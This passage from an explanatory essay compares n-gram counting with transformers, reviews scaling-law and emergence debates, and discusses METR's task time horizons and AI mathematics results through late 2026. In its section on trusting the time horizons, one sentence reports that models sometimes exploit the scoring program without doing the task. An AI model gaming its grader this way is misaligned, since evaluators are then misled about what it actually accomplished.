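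| 8-gram, 64 symbols, related rows | 4 × 10^12 | 25.7 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 12-gram, 256 symbols, related rows | 3 × 10^26 | 89.9 | 11.2 | 34.0 |

On unrelated rows, counting was clearly better than both neural models. Sharing parameters between rows doesn't help a network when the rows have nothing in common, and it can even do harm. On related rows, the transformer was slightly worse than counting in the small language and much better in the large ones. All three methods got worse as the languages became more complex, but counting got worse fastest.

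The older neural design did best in every comparison with related rows, but these languages had exactly the fixed window it assumes, so this doesn't show that it is better in general. More importantly, the transformer's advantage over counting depended on structure in the language. Ordinary language has a great deal of this structure, since a sentence about a cat helps predict sentences about dogs.

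### How much exact matching can predict

Ordinary text also contains a lot of repetition, which favours counting. *Infini-gram* measured how far exact matching can go when n has no fixed limit. A 5-gram table for 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes, and tables for longer sequences far more. Its program therefore stores the text itself and a list of every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the program can find and count them in a fraction of a second.

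To predict a token, the program finds the longest ending of the preceding text that occurs in its collection, then counts the tokens that follow it there. The full collection has five trillion tokens, but the researchers measured accuracy with a smaller one of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. The program assigned more than half of the probability to the actual next token in 47 per cent of cases. A 5-gram model of the same text did so in 29 per cent. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, the program's figure rose above 75 per cent.

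Nearly half of the tokens in ordinary documents can therefore be predicted by looking up what other people have written. Many of these tokens are easy. The program was good at finishing common phrases, names, and words of several tokens, such as "hippopotamus". It was not good at recalling facts, for example when it had to produce the first token of a name.

An accuracy of 47 per cent is also a poor guide to the loss. Like Goldberg's Shakespeare generator, the program gives zero probability to continuations that are absent from its text, so its loss is infinite. To get a usable loss, the researchers averaged its predictions with those of neural models. This reduced perplexity by up to 73 per cent compared with the neural model alone, and it helped even the largest version of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters. Where Llama 2 gave the actual token very little probability,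 exact matching still predicted it correctly more than 20 per cent of the time. The large model had not learned everything that can be found by counting the text, so it was not simply a count table with extra abilities.

### Matching a transformer with n-gram rules

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares n-gram predictions with a transformer's predictions rather than with the actual text. Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, then looked for simple rules that reproduced its predictions. Each rule uses up to seven preceding tokens and can keep a token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. After "Roxy loved to", for example, one rule matches a full stop, any one token, and then "loved to". In the training text, this pattern is most often followed by "play", which was also the transformer's first choice,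 although the story continued with "climb".

These options give 378 rules. For each token, Nguyen compared every rule's probabilities with the transformer's and selected the closest rule. The next table shows how often the selected rule and the transformer gave the highest probability to the same token on new stories.

| Rules available, using up to seven tokens | Agreement with the transformer |
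|---|---|
| One fixed rule: use the longest match | 56.7% |
| Best choice of match length | 65.6% |
| Best choice, with dropped tokens allowed | 71.1% |
| Best choice, with wildcards also allowed | 78.0% |

A different measure of closeness raised the last figure to 79 per cent. On Wikipedia, with a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer, agreement was 68 per cent.

Selecting the rule afterwards makes these figures much higher. The procedure uses the transformer's prediction to pick a rule, so nobody could use it to forecast that prediction. Adding rules also makes a close match more likely, whether or not the transformer does anything similar internally. Only the fixed rule predicts the next word without using the transformer's prediction, and it agreed with the transformer 56.7 per cent of the time. The other 21 points come from choosing among many rules after seeing the transformer's prediction.

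Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations. The high figure shows that most of the transformer's first choices resemble some short-range pattern in its training text, but it doesn't show how the transformer finds the right pattern, which may be the harder part of the task. Nguyen also considers it obvious that leading models go well beyond such rules, and gives the example of asking for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

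Nguyen trained five copies of the model on the same text in different orders. An n-gram rule usually fitted well where the five copies gave similar probabilities, even if the context was rare, but the rules often fitted badly where the probabilities differed.

### n-gram phases in training

Transformers rely on short-range statistics most heavily at the start of their training. In a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues, the predictions of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters first came to resemble plain word frequencies, then 2-gram probabilities, and then those of longer sequences up to at least 5-grams. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (October 2025) found the same order across 1,418 training snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Two newer designs that are not transformers, Mamba and RWKV, went through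 the same phases.

As the resemblance to longer sequences grew, the resemblance to shorter ones declined, most of all in the larger models. Nguyen saw a similar pattern. The transformer's predictions first moved towards rules that use four or fewer tokens of context, then away from them, while the fit with six- and seven-token rules was still improving when training ended.

The 2025 study also reports that three simple measures explain up to 98 per cent of the variance in the probabilities that models give to words: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words. This peak came early in training, when the models were doing little more than reproducing word frequencies. The figure then fell sharply, most of all in the largest models, although it stayed above 50 per cent. The largest models were already ahead of the smaller ones on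 standard tests of ability by then.

Even the remaining half is hard to interpret. A 5-gram model and a transformer both predict the same English, and any two competent predictors will agree on much of it, however differently they work. The test words also came from isolated sentences, so the models had no earlier paragraphs to use. The study does show that transformers learn n-gram statistics on the way to something else, a later phase that a count model doesn't have.

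### Counting inside the prompt

Large language models can also pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. This ability is called in-context learning. It has no equivalent in a table of counts from a training text, because such a table stays the same whatever the user types. (The caches that Goodman tested, which raise the probability of recently used words, are a distant relative.)

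Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, used random artificial languages to study how models learn from a prompt. Each language came from a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states and can produce only certain symbols in each one. A prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the model had to predict each symbol in turn. The test languages did not appear in training, so the model had to work out each one from the prompt.

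Transformers trained on this task did much better than recurrent and convolutional networks, most of which did worse than simple n-gram counting unless they had a great deal of training data. The researchers examined one transformer and found that it had learned to build a small n-gram model of each prompt. In its second and third layers, attention passed information from each token to the next, so every position carried information about the two tokens before it. In the fifth layer, attention went to earlier places in the prompt where the same two tokens had occurred and picked up the tokens that followed.

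Its predictions were therefore closer to those of a 3-gram model than to the true probabilities of the language. On a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, the distance was 0.21 to the 3-gram model and 0.36 to the true probabilities. Part of the latter distance was unavoidable, because the comparison covered only the first 100 symbols, which gave little information about the language. The predictions were closest, at 0.16, to those of a small network that received only n-gram statistics from the prompt and learned how to weight them. With enough training, the transformers still predicted the languages more accurately than ordinary n-gram models did.

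Akyürek and colleagues also built this kind of matching into other networks. This reduced perplexity on ordinary text by up to 6.7 per cent in models with 340 million parameters. Counting is thus a useful part of a language model, and transformers can learn it on their own.

Models trained on ordinary text can go beyond counting in some settings. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, used sequences in which the Markov chain is hidden. A typical example is a casino that secretly switches between a fair die and a loaded one. An observer sees only the rolls and has to infer which die is in use. The best prediction of the next roll uses earlier rolls as well as the latest, because they also carry information about the die.

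The study tested open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 234 versions of this problem, with up to 2,048 observations in the prompt. In many versions, the models' accuracy approached that of a method that already knew the true probabilities. In a typical comparison, Qwen2.5-7B beat n-gram models (with n from 1 to 4), an LSTM and a small transformer trained for the purpose, and a standard statistical method for such problems. The models did less well when the sequences were very random or the hidden state changed slowly. These conditions also made the problem harder for the method that knew the true probabilities.

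In a follow-up, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked which method the models were using. They compared 12 open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to several known algorithms. No single algorithm, including n-gram methods, matched the models in every setting. By contrast, a very small transformer trained on just one hidden process had become a fixed-window predictor, with weights nearly equal to the theoretical optimum for a window of eight. Whether a transformer works like an n-gram model therefore depends on what it was trained to do.

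### Losing to simple counting

Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) report the least favorable results for large models in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*. They generated random languages from automata with only three states and a three-letter alphabet. In one task, the model saw 30 strings from a language and had to complete a new string. In the other, each letter in a sequence was labeled 1 if the string up to that point belonged to the language and 0 if it didn't, and the model had to supply the last label.

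For example, the language might consist of strings with an even number of a's. The sequence could then end "...c1a0a", and the correct label is 1. An n-gram program solves this without counting the a's, by finding an earlier occurrence of "1a0a" and copying the symbol that followed it.

| Method | Completing strings | Supplying labels |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 53.3% | 68.9% |
| 4-gram counting | 89.6% | 91.1% |
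| 6-gram counting | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| Checking every possible automaton | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8% | 86.9% |
| o3-mini | 81.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 83.6% |

Every language model did worse than 4-gram counting on both tasks. The researchers tested open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from several companies, and commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Larger models did no better than smaller ones at supplying labels. For the three commercial models in the table, the score shown is the better of two, one from a prompt asking for an immediate answer and one from a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B received only the immediate-answer prompt. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models have learned particular languages but "not a general theory of language".

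Further results complicate that conclusion. When told that a three-state automaton had produced the labels, GPT-5 scored 96.7 per cent, as good as checking every possible automaton. It could solve the problem but had not worked out from the examples what kind of problem it was. The counting programs didn't need to identify the problem, because the researchers had written them for these tasks. On string completion, the same kind of explanation didn't help GPT-5, which scored 66.0 per cent. It scored 87.5 per cent when the prompt presented the automaton as a puzzle about a house with connected rooms, still slightly below 4-gram counting. GPT-5 was tested on only 30 languages, so its scores could be off by several points.

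Transformers in general don't have this weakness, since the small ones Akyürek and colleagues trained learned larger automata well. It seems to come from what large models learn, or fail to learn, from ordinary text. Prompt length may partly explain the contrast with the hidden Markov sequences. Those prompts contained up to 2,048 observations, and the models kept improving as they saw more, while the labelling task provided 29 labels.

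GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in these tests, so the results are not direct evidence about the models of late 2026. Later studies used related but different tasks. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast to construct automata for unfamiliar languages from formal descriptions. The models often failed, and hints corrected mainly shallow errors. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could infer a hidden layout from random walks in the prompt and then use it for another task. Leading reasoning models didn't fully solve this either, though many did much better than open models.

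*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (October 2026) is closest to the original comparison. It tested models by having them continue random sequences in which each symbol depended on a fixed number of earlier ones. Several models used short dependencies well, sometimes better than n-gram counting did. When each symbol depended on the previous eight, context often stopped helping the models or made them worse, while counting remained fairly stable. This happened even when the prompt stated the rules and their probabilities.

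### "Just a Markov chain"

A language model is a Markov chain, but calling it "just" a Markov chain wrongly implies that it must share the limits of chains built from counts. A transformer would share those limits only if it learned nothing about one context from another, and the comparison of related and unrelated rows shows that it does learn across contexts.

A long context also lets a model work through a problem in writing, because each intermediate result becomes part of the state and influences the steps that follow. The state of a 5-gram model is four tokens, which leaves almost no room for a partial result. If a model can save notes to a file and read them later, the file is part of the whole system's state, and the context window no longer limits how far back the system can reach.

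A sceptic could defend the narrower claim that language models predict mostly from short-range patterns, and the evidence partly supports this for the average token in simple text. But these averages, like the loss, can hide the few tokens that decide whether a proof or a program works, and none of these measurements isolates those tokens.

The random languages are better evidence of a real weakness, but they don't show that large models are bigger n-gram models. A table of counts from the training text would contain nothing about a newly invented language. The models usually scored well above guessing, so they were learning from the prompt. But they learned less from it than a few lines of counting code could, and the history of count models gave no reason to expect that shortcoming.

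## From better word prediction to new abilities: the benchmark evidence

Loss is the only measure available for the whole history of text generators, and its curves kept roughly the same shape when one design replaced another. But most people who ask how far language models will go want to know whether a model will be able to repair a program or finish a proof, and they can't tell that from a loss of 2.1 nats per token. Some researchers look for formulas that convert loss into test scores, while others measure abilities directly and extend the trend.

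### A task of 20 steps

Suppose a task requires a model to get 20 steps in a row right. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p^20. The table also gives the surprisal of a correct step and the number of steps in a row the model can get right half the time.

| Accuracy per step | Surprise per step (bits) | Success on 20 steps | Steps completed half the time |
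|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 1% | 3 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 98% | 693 |

As accuracy rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the surprise falls by two-thirds, but the success rate stays near zero. As accuracy rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the surprise falls by only 0.14 bits, but the success rate rises from 12 to 82 per cent. Someone who recorded only whether the model completed each task would see a long run of failures and then an apparently sudden ability, although the model had improved steadily. Halving the error rate also roughly doubles the length of task that the model can complete half the time.

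### Whether abilities follow any law

In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people who expect scaling laws to lead to human-level AI misunderstand what the laws describe. The laws forecast perplexity, which hardly matters to users, rather than the new abilities they care about. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that larger models had gained new abilities so far, but knew of no regularity that justified confidence that this would continue.

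They also suggested why it might stop. If models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training data, more data will stop helping once it no longer adds new tasks. They called the evidence on this incomplete but leaned towards the sceptical view, and saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would produce artificial general intelligence.

The abilities they had in mind are usually called emergent. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. It concludes that nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. Typically, models up to a certain size score about as well as guessing, and larger ones score well above that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised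 coding tasks among the abilities that seemed to appear this way.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so it hides gradual improvement just as the 20-step task does. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the three researchers plotted the same results with continuous measures, such as the loss on the correct answer, and mostly found smooth curves. They accepted that some jumps might be real.

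Their reply explains many of the jumps, but it doesn't make forecasting easy. In the 20-step example, a forecaster with a weak model could test single steps instead of waiting for a one-in-a-million success on the whole task, and a few hundred trials would show clear progress. But the forecaster would need to know which steps the task involves and how their success rates combine. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a smoothly changing measure would make abilities predictable, but thought such measures were hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills. The jump also matters in practice, even when explained, because a program that is 95 per cent correct may not run.

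### Forecasting test scores from smaller models

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often loss predicts test scores. They reanalysed a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues that had tested language models on 46 sets of questions and exercises. In the favourable case, the scores follow a simple formula:

y = a × e^(c·x) + b

Here y is the score, x is the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts a held-out text, and researchers fit the constants a, b and c to the results of smaller models. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, showed smooth, predictable improvement of this kind. On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped abruptly, were very noisy, showed no trend or got worse as the loss fell.

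The choice of held-out text also mattered. Gadre and colleagues trained models on several collections of web text, including C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, the C4 and RedPajama models followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed much better when they measured it on computer code. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, changing the held-out text reversed which of the two collections seemed better.

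Even the details of a test could change the result. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean curve in a second study, which used a different number of answer choices and changed other settings.

The 39 per cent doesn't estimate how many abilities are predictable in principle. BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, showed no trend in the second study because that study's models, with at most a billion parameters, covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was clearer in the first study, which covered a wider range. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may overcome some of the difficulties. But smoother scoring doesn't remove every jump, and they mention tasks that other researchers found "stubbornly emergent".

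*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they trained on the same data. This held across changes in size, design and even how the model divides text into tokens. If the finding is generally true, an LSTM that matched the loss of a transformer trained on the same data should also roughly match its abilities.

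Most historical comparisons don't meet the condition about training data. Goodman's count models were trained on business news, the LSTMs of the 2010s on the Penn Treebank, and GPT-2 on web pages. A chart of their perplexities therefore can't show how much ability each improvement brought.

### Measuring ability in human working time

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures ability directly. Its results are the longest series of this kind, and they begin with GPT-2. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model with tools, usually six times each, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success:

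log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs, and α and β are constants for that model. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. A model with a horizon of two hours is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
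|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

The figures for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision that raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR originally estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 but lowered the estimate after correcting a statistical mistake (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from METR's November 2026 update, which added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information for the figure.

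The growth rate depends on the starting date. In the January revision, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year. The November update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, according to Faisal.

### How far to trust the time horizons

The tasks are tidier than most work because they come with complete instructions and a program can score the results. The people METR timed knew little about each task beforehand, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who would take longer than someone familiar with the project. AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests do.

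Measurements are weakest for the longest tasks. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Models also sometimes exploit the scoring program without doing the task. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

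These problems affect the horizons more than the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

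Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks, allowing the relation between human time and difficulty to be curved. They found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for the models as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 took place in the range where difficulty hardly rose, but this doesn't explain the later growth from 30 minutes to 12 hours and beyond. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

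The length of task a model can complete also depends heavily on the required success rate. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, as in the 20-step example, the task length for 50 per cent success would be about three times the length for 80 per cent. METR's estimates for GPT-4 are 3.5 minutes and 37 seconds, a ratio of nearly six, probably because tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

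The sharpest criticism compares benchmarks with work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For the same models, the 80 per cent horizons Naam extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the leading models of September 2026, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, while the company data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one.

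Naam derived the benchmark side of this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than from METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Some tasks in the company data may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses. But a gap of more than 30 times is too large to ignore, and its direction agrees with METR's finding that models do worse on messy work. The time horizons are good evidence of rapid progress on well-defined, checkable tasks, but they don't show that a model can replace someone for a week.

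### A line through the earliest models

METR measured the older models years after their release, so nobody in 2020 could have drawn this trend. With those measurements, we can now calculate what someone would have predicted from the first few models. The table uses a straight line fitted to the logarithms of those models' horizons, which assumes a constant doubling time.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Predicted for February 2026 | Predicted for November 2026 |
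|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 6.9 months | 2.5 hours | 6.2 hours |
| The same and GPT-3.5 | 9.0 months | 24 minutes | 49 minutes |
| The same and GPT-4 | 7.8 months | 1 hour | 2.3 hours |
| *Actual leading model* | | *about 12 hours* | *about a work week* |

Every line correctly predicts exponential growth but is far too low. The prediction from the three earliest models is about 30 times too short for February 2026 and, if a work week is 40 hours, about 50 times too short for November. More data didn't reliably help. GPT-2 and GPT-3 alone give a closer prediction than the longer series, but this must be partly luck, because rounding GPT-2's two seconds differently would change the result a lot.

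Even forecasts based on the full series up to 2025 were too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her forecast to 24 hours because growth might have accelerated. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and by November the measured horizon was about a work week.

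A forecaster who didn't know that the doubling time would fall would have underestimated growth. Overestimating it is just as possible, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. METR rejects S-curve fits for its data, arguing that growth shows no sign of slowing and that small changes in the measurements would move the predicted ceiling enormously. That is a good reason not to trust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that growth has no ceiling.

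The series cannot start much before GPT-2. Goodman's count models of 2001, for example, couldn't attempt the tasks at all, so extending a doubling time of 196 days back to them would give a meaningless horizon of less than a billionth of a second.

### How the recipe changed

METR found that time horizons doubled in about seven months or less. Better prediction alone would probably have improved them much more slowly. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, ten times as much compute cut a transformer's reducible loss by about 19 per cent. If developers had increased compute tenfold every year, and errors per step had fallen in proportion to the reducible loss, the arithmetic of the 20-step example implies that the length of tasks would have grown by about 24 per cent a year. At that rate, it would have doubled in a little over three years.

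This is a rough calculation, because errors at the steps that decide whether a model succeeds at a task can fall much faster than the average loss. But developers also changed how they train and use the models.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 only continued text. Given a quiz question, such a model might answer it or add more questions, because both are common on web pages. Instruction tuning, which became standard around 2022, trains the model further on requests paired with good responses. It is still next-token prediction, but on text chosen to show the desired behaviour. Developers usually added training on human preferences. In this training, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly.

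Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks changes the goal of training more fundamentally. Ordinary training raises the probability of the tokens that a person actually wrote. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward instead:

J = Σ p(y | x) × R(y)

Here x is a problem, y is a complete answer by the model, and the sum covers all possible answers. R(y) is the reward, for example 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Calculating the reward requires a way to recognise a correct answer, but nobody has to supply one. In practice the model might write 16 answers, of which two pass. Training then makes the tokens of those two more probable and those of the other 14 less probable.

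Irreducible loss therefore does not limit this kind of training. A mathematician can word a proof in thousands of ways, so no model could predict every word, but a checker gives full reward to any correct proof. Even if we measured the entropy of English precisely, we would not know how close a model is to its best possible performance on such tasks.

Prediction still matters, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes succeeds. At 50 per cent accuracy per step, a model completes the 20-step task about once in a million attempts, so training has almost no successes to strengthen. At 90 per cent, it succeeds about once in eight attempts. A lower loss can therefore make a task learnable long before the model performs it reliably.

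From late 2024, developers also trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. This lets a model use far more compute on a hard question than on an easy one.

One series of tests removes this advantage. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how well models answer without written reasoning on 43 benchmarks from different fields. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. This growth is much slower than in METR's series, where models may reason and use tools. The tasks differ, so the horizons aren't directly comparable, but the difference in growth suggests that much of METR's trend comes from reasoning and tools.

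The slower series has also accelerated. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the newer model's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the test is now almost too easy for it. The researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028. These models have all had extensive post-training, so even this series doesn't measure next-token prediction alone.

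Tools can improve results without changing the model or its loss. Suppose a model gets each of 20 steps right 90 per cent of the time, and a test program detects every mistake and allows one more try. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which happens 1 per cent of the time, so success on the whole task rises from 12 to 82 per cent. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because real tests miss some mistakes and a model may repeat an error. But checking and retrying is one reason models that can run their own code complete much longer programming tasks.

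Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, show the combined effect of these changes. The paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025), reported a best score of 8 per cent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

The comparison overstates the improvement in the models themselves, because the later model could use tools. The first scores were also low partly because Phan and colleagues had rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. But a rise from 8 to 74 per cent in 22 months is far too large for these differences to explain most of it, and nobody could have forecast it from any published loss curve.

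### Where the new recipe works less well

Reinforcement learning has helped most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented evaluations relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that required judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

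Results since 2024 partly support the argument Narayanan and Kapoor made that year, since the biggest gains did not come from scaling next-token prediction alone. They also suggested that models might improve by learning from their own attempts, as game-playing programs do, and named code generation as a promising area. But they expected such methods to produce large gains only in exceptional cases, and those cases have turned out to include much of programming and mathematics. There is less support for their suspicion that models can do little beyond the tasks in their training data, because in 2026 models solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before.

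A single trend line from Markov chains to the present would combine different kinds of measurement. Results up to GPT-3 mostly measure how well systems predict text that people wrote. Later results increasingly measure how well systems complete tasks when they have trained on their own attempts and have time to reason and tools to check their work.

The newer record is short, and its growth rate may be temporary. Developers began reinforcement learning with little compute, so they could multiply the amount quickly. If that explains the faster growth since 2024, progress should slow once this training takes up a large share of all compute. METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in its November update, close to the range measured since 2023, so no slowdown had appeared by then.

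## Forecasts based on earlier text generators and how they turned out

METR added GPT-2 and GPT-3 to its trend only in hindsight, but between 2015 and 2022 several writers published forecasts based on the text generators of the time. By late 2026, enough had happened to judge some of their claims.

### What AI systems had done by late 2026

Mathematics and theoretical computer science provide the clearest test of these forecasts, because sceptics often doubted that text generators would ever reason abstractly, and because a program such as Lean can check a proof line by line.

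On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. It had tried its latest internal model on about 4,000, according to the blog of Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist. The model therefore solved nearly one problem in ten, using about three hours of heavy computing per solution. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which states that even when some solution satisfies 99 per cent of the equations in a system, finding one that satisfies just 1 per cent can be as hard as any problem in the class NP. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof since about 2009. She found the model's write-up almost unreadable, but after weeks of study she traced the main innovation to a new method of encoding data.

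In November the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in the late 2000s. According to the company's announcement, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system found the proof while running a non-public Anthropic model.

The conjecture is about polynomials that take bits as inputs and give values between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies noticeably, at least one bit must influence it substantially. Aaronson (2026) explains the connection to quantum computing in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. The probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, with a degree at most twice the number of times the algorithm reads its input. An ordinary computer can therefore repeatedly read the most influential remaining bit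 until the unread bits hardly matter. So for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. Lean checked the proof, and Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) related its four main steps to earlier work in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*.

The largest results came later that month. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), published on 25 November, Aaronson lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from Anthropic and proofs from both companies that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. OpenAI had also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Another OpenAI proof shows that the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes roughly N × √(log N) linear operations for N data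 points, fewer than the N × log N of the standard method from the 1960s. In both cases, Aaronson was most surprised that the AI had proved a lower bound, meaning that no method can do substantially better.

Fourteen months earlier, in September 2025, Aaronson had found AI useful for getting unstuck on a proof but judged that it "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This was a reasonable description of AI at the time, but it would have been badly wrong as a forecast for the end of 2026.

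All this is good evidence about forecasts of what systems built on language models would achieve, but much weaker evidence about next-token prediction alone. The leading models have had extensive post-training, and PSI's model worked inside a research system whose contribution Aaronson could not judge. OpenAI's October results come closer to showing what a single model can do, because the company apparently used one general model without a special system around it. But nobody has published a test of a model of that size trained only to continue text, so forecasts about scaling prediction alone remain partly unresolved.

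### The LessWrong thread of June 2015

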